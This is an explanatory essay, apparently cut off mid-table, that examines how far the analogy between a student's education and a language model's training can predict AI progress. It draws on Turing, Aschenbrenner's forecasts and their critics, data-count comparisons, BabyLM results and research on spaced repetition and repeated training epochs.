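# Human learning as an analogy for progress in machine learning, and where the analogy fails

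## The comparison between a student and a model in training

People who explain progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often compare a language model to a student. A language model is a program that produces text. Current models also write software, solve mathematical problems and do parts of scientific work. In this comparison, a model in training reads and practises, passes increasingly hard exams, and should eventually be ready for research.

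The AI industry also uses this comparison. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. When The Information asked OpenAI researcher Noam Brown about progress towards that goal, he said he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. In Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026), scientists similarly liken working with AI to working with a very good graduate student who answers in minutes instead of a week.

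Comparing a student to a model in training is harmless as a figure of speech. But when someone uses the comparison to forecast progress in machine learning, the forecast is only as reliable as the likeness between two rather different processes.

### The two paths

A future researcher spends about twelve years at school, learning to read, write and calculate, along with a little of many subjects. At university the student narrows down to one field and works through its textbooks and problem sets, with teachers correcting the mistakes. Examinations at each stage help decide who goes on. A doctorate is closer to an apprenticeship, in which the student works for years on real problems beside an established researcher. According to Data & Society, doctoral students learn how to recognise a good question, which methods suit it, and which results need more work before publication. The researcher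 then works independently, and much of this work is open-ended research. The researcher must also choose the approach and judge what would count as an answer, with no automatic score. The same person goes through every stage, and each stage builds on what that person kept from the one before.

A model's training begins with pretraining, for which developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes an error, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The error is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the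 numbers inside it that determine its output, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with more text. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens in this way. Developers do not program particular skills into the model at this stage. According to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, such capabilities are implicit in the task of prediction.

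A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use nearly the same procedure on a much smaller set of examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. For mathematics and programming, a program can score attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called training on such checkable rewards the major new stage of 2025. Karpathy observed that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, without anyone showing them how.

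Developers then measure the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and release it, after which the weights normally stay fixed. Apart from the weights, the model can draw only on its context window, the text it can consult while it works, such as the user's instructions, documents and its own output so far. Context windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. A window that large lets a model learn a good deal during a session. Google's researchers put a textbook and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it translated from English into Kalamang at the level of a person. But this did not change the weights, so once the session ends the model can no longer do this unless somebody supplies the books again.

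The student's path and the model's match best in the middle. In a post that Limboy republished, Karpathy pairs the parts of a textbook with the stages of training. The exposition corresponds to pretraining and the worked examples to supervised fine-tuning. The practice problems, which give the student an answer to aim for but no solution, correspond to reinforcement learning. "They have to read, and they have to practice," he writes of the models. The comparison describes well how developers prepare training data, but it covers only textbook study and has no counterpart to the doctorate.

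### From Turing's child machine to a ladder of school years

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed educating a machine before the field of artificial intelligence had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to program by hand a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people would need fifty years, provided that they discarded none of their work. He suggested programming the mind of a child instead, and then teaching it.

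Turing pictured a child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He assumed, as a first approximation, that a machine would need about as much teaching as a human child. The experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

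Some of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, which make the events just before them more or less likely to recur. This is basically reinforcement learning, and Turing saw its main weakness, which is that a pupil taught only this way can get no more information from the teacher than the number of rewards and punishments allows. A child who had to find out the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would receive a great many blows. The teacher therefore needs another way to communicate, such as a language for giving instructions. Developers today have arrived at a similar arrangement, in which models learn mostly from text and rewards come later.

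Turing also thought that some differences between a machine and a child mattered less than others. The machine would have no legs, so it could not fetch the coal, and other children would make fun of it at school, but he thought engineers and tutors could work around these problems. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the machine. Such a teacher has to judge the machine by its performance, much as someone reading a table of benchmark scores does.

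In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used the comparison to make a forecast. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) assigned each of OpenAI's models a school level and extended the sequence to higher levels. The table lists these levels, with the estimates of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) that he took from the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Rung | What impressed people | Training compute |
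|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | An occasional semi-coherent paragraph, though it could barely count to five | About 4 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary-school pupil | Simple tasks after a few examples, some poetry, very basic arithmetic | About 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-schooler | Sophisticated code, and better scores than most high-schoolers on college-entrance tests | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ |
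| Forecast for 2027 | AI researcher or engineer | Work on one problem for weeks without help | About 100,000 times GPT-4's "effective" compute |

The last entry comes from multiplying two trends. Physical compute for leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result at a similar rate. Together, these trends increase what Aschenbrenner calls effective compute by a factor of ten a year, or 10⁴ over four years. He gave a range of 10³ to 10⁶ by the end of 2027, with a best guess around 10⁵, about the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To this he added "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that keep a model from using what it has learned, for instance by letting it write out its reasoning or use a computer.

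These trends give a multiple of computing power, and the comparison with schooling is needed to turn that multiple into a prediction about what job a model could do. If one increase of that size took models from preschool to the top of high school, another should take them to the level of a doctorate or beyond. Aschenbrenner estimated that models were developing at about three times the pace of a child.

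His evidence for the rungs was largely exam results. On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, the best models scored about 5% in 2021, 50% in mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. A computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

The ladder's labels make it easy to miss that GPT-4 is not an older GPT-2 in the way that a high-schooler is an older preschooler. OpenAI trained a new model with several thousand times the compute. The ladder therefore compares different models, each with far more resources than the one before, and does not show how a single model develops.

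In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the chapter that contains the ladder, Aschenbrenner calls comparing AI with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and the analogy "highly imperfect", though informative. He grants that GPT-4 was uneven and that his forecast has large error bars. A model in pretraining skims a dense mathematics textbook, he writes, while a student reads a couple of pages, talks them over with friends, fails at a problem and tries again until the material clicks. People turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, but models had no equivalent way to move what they learned in the context window back into the weights. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago. But he expects engineers to remove nearly all of these handicaps soon.

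Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed the forecast's comparison of models with teenagers, arguing that a single scale for human and model intelligence hides differences between them. Models of the time could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which a typical teenager cannot do. But they also invented court cases for legal briefs and recommended glue for thickening pizza sauce, and a teenager is the safer choice for those tasks. A position on such a scale is a kind of average, and two students with the same average may be suited to quite different jobs.

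Kannegieter also cited test results in which GPT-4 never got above 10% accuracy in arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in the training data, the best model had reached 43% by July 2024, compared with a human average of 84%. He concluded that language models cannot reason, and that neither scale nor unhobbling was likely to change this by 2027.

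That conclusion has not held up well. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Karpathy (2025) wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that most of the progress of 2025 came from much longer reinforcement learning runs on models of roughly the same size. Developers could now also get better results by letting a model reason for longer before it answered. Aschenbrenner had described almost exactly this as an unhobbling that might need only a small amount of reinforcement learning. His chart of ever larger base models, the part of his account that looks most like a child growing up, was a worse guide to that year. In September 2026 OpenAI reached its goal of a research intern, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that people direct and that completes clearly specified pieces of research, some of which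 would take an experienced researcher several days.

Kannegieter's objection to the single axis has held up much better. He pointed out that every game of Go, the board game at which machines became superhuman by playing against themselves, has a clear winner, while most tasks have no such criterion. The gains from reinforcement learning have been largest near tasks that a program can check, and Karpathy calls the resulting profile "jagged". OpenAI's internal figures also look jagged. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, although that share partly reflects what researchers choose to delegate and so does not measure how well the models plan. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by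 March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. That ability would separate the "researcher" from the company's "intern", and it is close to what Data & Society says a doctorate is for.

### The argument and the causes it relies on

Written out in steps, the reasoning from student to model goes like this:

1. In people, study and practice raise test scores.
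2. People with high scores who continue in their field often become researchers.
3. Models' test scores also rise with training.
4. Therefore models, if their training continues, will become researchers.

The comparison between a student and a model in training is an argument by analogy. Paul Bartha gives the general form of such arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). If a source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, we conclude that the target has that feature too, or a similar one. Here the student is the source, the model is the target, and the further feature is becoming a researcher.

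Counting the resemblances between two things does little to show that they are alike in some further way. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These resemblances are real, but they give little support to his conclusion unless moons and rotation have something to do with life. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives a more obvious example. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

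In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out conditions beyond likeness for an acceptable analogy. The source and target must share observable properties, and in the source those properties must be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer. There must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Finally, the target must not be known to lack a property or cause essential to the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, but Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

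Bartha considers these conditions too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy between things that have no observable properties. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electrical fluid studied in laboratories, and guessed that it shares a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. He knew of no cause that tied the thirteenth to the rest, but it was still a good guess. Moreover, which differences are essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Bartha keeps two requirements, which he calls prior association and potential for generalization. The first is a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred one. The second is a reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it.

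Either account answers some popular complaints about the student comparison. Models have no biological neurons, childhood or classroom, but *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as one system of relations that holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Turing's remarks about legs and coal make the same point. The argument would be damaged if a cause that operates in the student were missing from the model.

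A case from pharmacology is a closer parallel to examinations. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Until then only morphine had done that. He guessed that meperidine might also kill pain, and it did. The curled tail was a useful sign of pain relief because both drugs act on the same receptors, as later research established. A test score likewise supports a forecast about research if whatever produces the score also produces the research, and for a model that has to be shown separately.

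It also matters how much one wants from the argument. Bartha distinguishes between showing that a claim is worth investigating and showing that it has some degree of probability. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and for the modest purpose of getting people to take the possibility seriously his ladder did rather well. As a source of probabilities or dates it needs the causal connections. (A bad argument can of course have a true conclusion, and the research that models produced in 2026 is direct evidence on this one.)

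The argument relies on claims about causes in three places, and the one closest to the conclusion is the word "continue". High scorers become researchers by doing research for years under somebody who corrects them, and each project prepares them better for the next. A model would need some equivalent, which could be further training on research tasks or saved notes that work as well as changed weights. But reinforcement learning requires scores, and open-ended research does not provide them.

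The next step in the comparison is to infer a talent for research from a high score. An examination can be short because human candidates have many abilities in common that nobody needs to test. Examiners do not check whether a candidate will remember next week what she worked out today, or whether she can tell that a line of work has stopped making sense, because they can take a fair amount of both for granted. They cannot do so with a model. A model may also make up court cases, a fault that school examinations are not designed to catch.

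Last, the argument requires a model's scores to rise mainly through skill that carries over to new problems. Study usually builds such skill in people, but Aschenbrenner himself remarks that rereading one textbook over and over may produce memorization instead of understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has raised the same doubt with a story about two students, one of whom practises vastly more than the other. The amount of practice matters because a student who does well after one textbook and a few hundred exercises cannot have seen every type of question, and must be relying on something more general. A model that has read much of the public internet might have seen most types already.

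## How much experience people and models need

Nobody can say how many types of question appeared in a model's training data without knowing how much text it was trained on. Researchers therefore count the words people hear and read, count pretraining tokens, and convert one into the other. The totals differ so much that some researchers doubt whether pretraining corresponds to anything in a human life.

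### Counting the words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough bounds on how many words a person hears and reads. At the upper end, a child hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and 200 million by age twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds about ten million words a year, so a well-read twenty-year-old might reach 400 million. At the lower end, a child in a home with little talk hears about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five and 30 million by twenty.

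Newer estimates mostly fall between these bounds. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) draws on hand-transcribed recordings of 42 children, who heard about 1,537 words an hour from adults. At twelve waking hours a day, that is 561,000 words a month, or about 34 million by age five. A child one standard deviation above the middle hears 1.71 times as much, which would be 58 million words by that age, and a child one standard deviation below hears about 20 million. Estimates from the earlier studies collected in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) range from 6 to 60 million. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million for a thirteen-year-old, with a range of 50 to 200 million, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million for a person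 of college age.

Companies often keep the size of their models' training sets secret, but developers of open models tend to publish it. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, an open model it released in 2025, which is more than twice the figure for Llama 3. *Reading Without a Reader* assumes 1.3 tokens to a word. At that rate, Qwen3's training set is about 27.7 trillion words, roughly 70,000 times the 400 million words of Frank's well-read twenty-year-old.

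| Person | Words heard or read | Qwen3's text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower bound | 6 million | 4,600,000 |
| Five-year-old, from hourly recordings | 34 million | 800,000 |
| Thirteen-year-old | 100 million | 280,000 |
| College-aged adult | 350 million | 80,000 |
| Well-read twenty-year-old, upper bound | 400 million | 70,000 |

These ratios are accurate only to within a factor of about two, because Qwen3's text includes computer code and more than a hundred languages, for which 1.3 tokens per word is a guess. But no plausible correction would bring the ratios close to one. An adult reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 210,000 years to read that much text.

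Estimates of the data gap between people and models tend to be out of date because training sets keep growing. Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude in 2023, when he could compare people with models trained on half a trillion to a few trillion tokens. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) still gives three to four orders, although the two figures it cites, 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 100 million words for a thirteen-year-old, are five orders apart.

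### What ten times more text buys

The error that a model makes in predicting text falls in a regular way as the model and its training set grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the average error per token (the −log *p* of pretraining), *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the extra error from a finite model and finite text. The fitted values were about 1.69 for *E*, 406 for *A*, 411 for *B*, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

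Ten times more text multiplies the last term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52, which removes roughly half of the error due to limited text. (Epoch AI later re-analysed the same experiments and got an exponent nearer 0.37, which would remove a little more than half.) Each tenfold increase removes the same proportion of a shrinking error. Going from one billion to ten billion tokens lowers the term from 1.24 to 0.65, while going from one trillion to ten trillion lowers it from 0.18 to 0.09. The later step takes a thousand times as much additional text and gives about a seventh of the improvement. It raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token by about 9%.

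Children seem to learn words differently. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* reports that children, unlike language models, get better at picking up new words as they hear more language. Vocabulary and prediction error are different measures, so the two curves do not contradict each other, but the formula does not support the expectation that a model will speed up with experience as a child does.

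A small reduction in average error can also hide a large change in ability. Most tokens are easy to predict from nearby words, and a skill that matters for only one token in ten thousand hardly changes the average. The formula predicts *L* quite well, but not which skills will appear or when. It also assumes that the additional text is new, since a model generally learns less from the same text the second time.

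### Models trained on a child's word budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how far a model can get with only as much text as a child gets. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules, which limit total training, including repeats, to ten times those amounts. The organisers supply a corpus of transcribed speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, recorded dialogue and simplified encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use other text.

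These models do best on grammar. The standard test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of a thousand sentence pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, found that the best entry in their review, GPT-BERT, reached 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. *Reading Without a Reader* gives 80.5% for Pythia-410m, a small conventional model, after about 300 billion tokens. That is about the same as GPT-BERT's score with 10 million words, although Pythia-410m had over 20,000 times as much text.

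This comparison somewhat favors GPT-BERT. It went through its small corpus several times, and part of its training was to fill in hidden words from the words before and after them, which a child listening to speech cannot do. A conventional model that predicts only the next word scored just 75% after training on 100 million words. Even so, a model evidently does not need trillions of tokens to learn most of what BLiMP tests. Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 million words mainly improves performance on constructions that a model already handles fairly well.

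Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", the one in the main clause, to the front. A learner who followed the rule "move the first *is*" would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on child-sized corpora of either 10 or 50 million words barely beat chance at forming questions. Children are close to adult grammar by age five, after about 50 million words.

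The most recent results show that the success is narrow. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026, including the top one, which their autonomous research system had developed. Scores ranged from 67% to 73% on BLiMP. They ranged from 36% to 41% on everyday physical knowledge, such as what an object can be used for, where random guessing would score 37.5%. Scores for tracking the contents of boxes after a series of moves ranged from 17% to 29%. Guessing among five answers scored about 20% in the 2025 version of that test.

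Perhaps the most telling failure concerns learning from instructions. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace some of their tests, which require extra training for each task, with tests that give the model only a written prompt and no examples. They gave up because models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from their context window. Earlier work found that the internal mechanisms for this kind of learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least five times the lifetime total of Frank's well-read twenty-year-old. Yet, as Frank points out, even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

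There is only weak evidence that children get better material than language models do. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, found nothing uniquely valuable in such speech for training models, and concluded that children learn more efficiently from their input than models do. Bazin and colleagues report equal BLiMP scores for models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia and models trained on the same amount of conversation with children. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on the recorded input of individual children, found that the composition of the input matters somewhat. But the simplified speech adults use with children, which seems to help children a good deal, appears to do little for language models.

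Babies and language models also learn words in a different order. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025) describes how English-speaking babies start with words such as "mommy" and "hi", while models' first words include "on", "you" and "his". Babies largely start with words for what matters to them, whereas the order for models depends largely on how often words appear in the text. A model that matches a child's score on a grammar test probably did not learn grammar the way a child does.

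### What pretraining corresponds to

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said he did not think pretraining had a human analogue. Patel had suggested childhood and schooling, when a person learns a great deal about the world without yet doing a job, and also the billions of years of evolution that preceded them. Sutskever saw some likeness in both. But he said that a fifteen-year-old, who has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, knows it "much more deeply somehow" and would not make the mistakes that models make.

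People know less than large models, in that no single person could match one on a quiz covering every subject. Depth of knowledge is harder to measure. Sutskever's example of lacking it was a model that fixes one programming bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when the user complains. Depth in this sense is close to reliability, which counting the facts a person knows or looking at their exam marks would measure poorly. Childhood is also a poor match for a model's training because of the amount of text involved. A child who needed 36 trillion tokens to get through school would be a very slow learner, yet the trained model can learn to translate Kalamang from one set of books.

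That combination is easier to understand if pretraining both fills the weights with knowledge, as schooling does, and builds the ability to learn quickly from a few examples, which a child seems to have almost from the start. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum makes a similar point in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*. He says people begin by being intelligent about simple things and go on to harder ones, while an AI system can start out "very dumb" and become very smart. Evolution is the natural candidate to explain the child's head start.

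Karpathy defended this comparison, with reservations, in October 2025, when he described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, a practical way to give a network a starting point that animals inherit. He was answering Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, who had objected to the whole approach in an interview with Patel the month before. Sutton argued that animals do not learn by imitating examples of correct behaviour. They act, see what happens and adjust, as squirrels do without any schooling. A language model learns to predict what a person would say next, which is different from predicting what the world will do next.

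Sutton's objection is largely right about how animals learn during their lives, but it does not explain what they start with. Some prey animals can run within hours of birth, as Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, and they have had no time to learn this by trial and error. The objection is also weaker when comparing a model with a student, because students learn a good deal from text and worked examples, though only after years of acting in the world. A model learns in the opposite order, first from text and then by trial and error.

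In *The space of minds*, Karpathy argues that a substitute for evolution does not produce something like an animal, because different pressures shape animals and language models. An animal faces many tasks at once and can die from failing at any one of them, so it needs fairly general competence. Training shapes a language model first to imitate human text, then to earn rewards on chosen problems, and then to please users. Failures such as miscounting the letters in a word are not fatal to a model, so they can persist alongside impressive skills. Karpathy calls these models "ghosts" because they are made from the written traces of people and have no body or survival instinct. On this account, it is a mistake to predict a model's next ability from what an animal or a child would learn next.

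The human genome is too small to store a large record of our ancestors' experience. This makes it hard to take literally the explanation, sometimes offered, that children need less data than models because their ancestors already collected the rest. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Most of that has nothing specifically to do with the brain. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times the size of the genome.

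A small genome could still hold a very good method of learning. The program that trains a language model is also short compared with the weights it produces. Sutskever suggests that evolution supplied a small amount of the most useful information, though perhaps quite a lot for sight and movement. He notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already had excellent vision at age five.

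Inherited knowledge is much less able to explain how people learn mathematics and programming. Writing is about five thousand years old and computer programming less than a century, too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically. Yet people learn mathematics and programming from a few textbooks. In Patel's interview, Sutskever infers that people have a better general way of learning, not just more inherited knowledge. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities and finding one's way in space. These would help with counting and geometry, but it is less clear how they would help with abstract algebra.

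So the reply from evolution holds in a revised form, which is that evolution made people better learners but gave them little of the missing data. This is closer to Turing's comparison, in which evolution corresponds to the experimenter's repeated changes to the child machine's design. Today's counterpart would be researchers' decades of work on network designs and training methods, which would still leave the 36 trillion tokens unexplained.

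### Counting sight, touch and action

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has popularised calculations that include sensory input. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the two optic nerves together carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes alone. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes each come to 144 trillion bytes. By this measure, a small child and a large model have received roughly the same amount of data.

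Bytes are a poor measure of experience. Someone who looks at a wall for an hour receives billions of them and learns next to nothing, because each moment is almost identical to the last. Gwern argues that images and sound contain far less information than their raw data rate suggests, once the predictable parts are removed. He also points out that blind and deaf people often have normal reasoning ability. If visual data made up for how little text people see compared with models, children born blind should have great difficulty learning to think, and they don't. Blind children still touch things, move around and talk to people, so the argument counts against the importance of sight more than against that of bodily experience in general.

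Experiments that add pictures to a small training set have been disappointing. No entry with images beat the organisers' own baseline models in the 2024 or 2025 BabyLM competitions. Charpentier and colleagues think the competition's setup may be partly responsible, since it supplied images in an already processed form, and only one team entered that track in 2025. Captioned photographs also differ greatly from what a child sees when a parent holds up a cup and names it. Wai Keen Vong of New York University trained a model on video from a camera worn by one child. The model learned to connect some words with objects, but it was still far from being able to hold a conversation. Vong told Scientific American that the right type of data could narrow the gap dramatically.

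Acting may matter more than seeing, because a child can choose what to find out next. In theory, a learner who asks well-chosen questions needs far fewer examples than one who has no say in what it sees. Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children explore rather randomly and will watch the same video hundreds of times. BabyLM ran a crude test in 2025 by allowing a larger model to correct or score a small model's attempts during training. According to Choshen and colleagues, none of these entries did better than those that learned from text alone. However, a larger model is a poor substitute for a parent, and the small models had no environment to act in.

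### Too much capacity instead of too much data

Gwern has proposed a different explanation, which he calls speculative. A brain has something like 100 trillion adjustable connections and at most a few hundred million words to learn from, or about 250,000 connections for every word. The largest Llama 3 model, by contrast, was trained on nearly thirty words for every weight. Brains do much besides language, so the comparison is very loose. Gwern suggests that the brain's spare capacity, together with a way of learning that discourages exact storage, lets people generalise from so little.

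He reasons that memorizing gets in the way of understanding. Training adjusts a model's weights towards whatever nearby solution lowers the error, and the nearest one usually combines stored text with many shortcuts. These shortcuts work on text similar to the training text but fail on text that is less similar. A more general solution may exist, but it is far from the starting weights, and a network can reach it only if it has many spare weights and training changes them in large steps. A learner that worked this way would retain few details as it learned, which would fit the fact that adults remember almost nothing of their early childhood and struggle to memorize a single page, while a large model may retain a page after one reading.

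Some evidence tentatively supports this theory. Larger models learn more from each token than smaller ones, and very small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorize the answers first and find the general rule much later. Gwern also cites Kim Peek, who could recite whole books but had trouble explaining common proverbs. But he acknowledges research on spaced study in which people who memorize better also understand better, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats the two as opposed. Finding a rule for toy arithmetic is also much simpler than mastering English.

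The proposal can be tested. Gwern would train a model of ten to a hundred trillion weights, far larger than usual, on a varied collection about the size of BabyLM's 100 million words. Training would alternate between very large and small adjustments to the weights. He expects the model to do badly on ordinary benchmarks for most of its training, so developers who judged it by its early scores would probably stop too soon.

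## What repetition does

A learner who runs short of new material can go over the old material again, as students do before exams. Developers used to train most large language models on each text only once, but new text is getting scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. How much the shortage matters depends on how much a model learns from training on the same text again.

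### How people learn from going over something again

People remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they do it all at once, which psychologists call the spacing effect. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, combined 31 results from classroom studies with more than 3,000 learners. The average advantage of spacing was 0.54 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77), which puts the average student who spaced their study ahead of about 70% of those who crammed. The advantage tended to be larger when the final test came later. *Judging the credibility of websites* cites a higher figure, 0.85, for research on learning verbal facts.

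Trying to recall something also works better than reading it again. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes the basic experiment, in which two groups study the same material. One group then studies it again while the other spends the same time taking a test on it, so a difference in study time cannot explain the result. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* summarises a meta-analysis by Rowland, which found an average advantage of 0.50 standard deviations for testing across 61 studies.

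This advantage can take time to appear. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* describes an experiment in which some people studied a list of 40 words five times, while others studied it once and tried to recall it four times. The people who had only studied remembered more after five minutes, but those who had tested themselves remembered more after a week. Learners are also poor judges of what works. In *Is spacing really the “friend of induction”?*, 123 people recognised 75% of the items they had seen at intervals and 66% of those they had seen in a block, yet 71% thought they had learned more from the blocks.

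The gap between sessions matters partly because the reader changes in the meantime, so she reads the same text differently the second time. After a week, she has forgotten some of a chapter and has to retrieve the rest from memory. *Beyond the Distributed Practice Effect* suggests this retrieval as a possible benefit of spreading out one's reading. She may also have failed at a problem since the first reading and come back with a question. She can skim the familiar pages and slow down at the one she didn't understand.

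A model also changes between one pass and the next, because the first pass adjusted its weights. The second pass hardly changes the weights where the model already gives the correct token a high probability, so training concentrates on what the model has yet to learn. But the model does not choose what to look at or read with a question in mind. It receives every token again, in an order the developers set, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the same words more probable. After enough passes, the model can easily reduce its error by storing those words.

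### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion weights, for as many as 1,500 epochs. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. They assumed that each epoch is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, because the model has already learned part of what the text contains. Adding up this shrinking series gives, to a good approximation,

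*D*′ = *U* + *U* · *R*∗ · (1 − exp(−*R*/*R*∗))

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four epochs means *R* = 3. *D*′ is the amount of new text that would have been equally useful. Fitting the formula to the results gave a value of 15.4 for the constant *R*∗, which means each repetition is worth about 6% less than the last.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens and trains for four epochs. Then *R*/*R*∗ is 0.195 and exp(−0.195) is 0.823, so the three repetitions are equivalent to 15.4 × 0.177, or about 2.73 times the original text. Adding the first pass gives the equivalent of about 373 billion unique tokens, slightly less than the 400 billion the model has processed. The next table gives the results for other numbers of epochs.

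| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,058 billion |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,517 billion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,639 billion |

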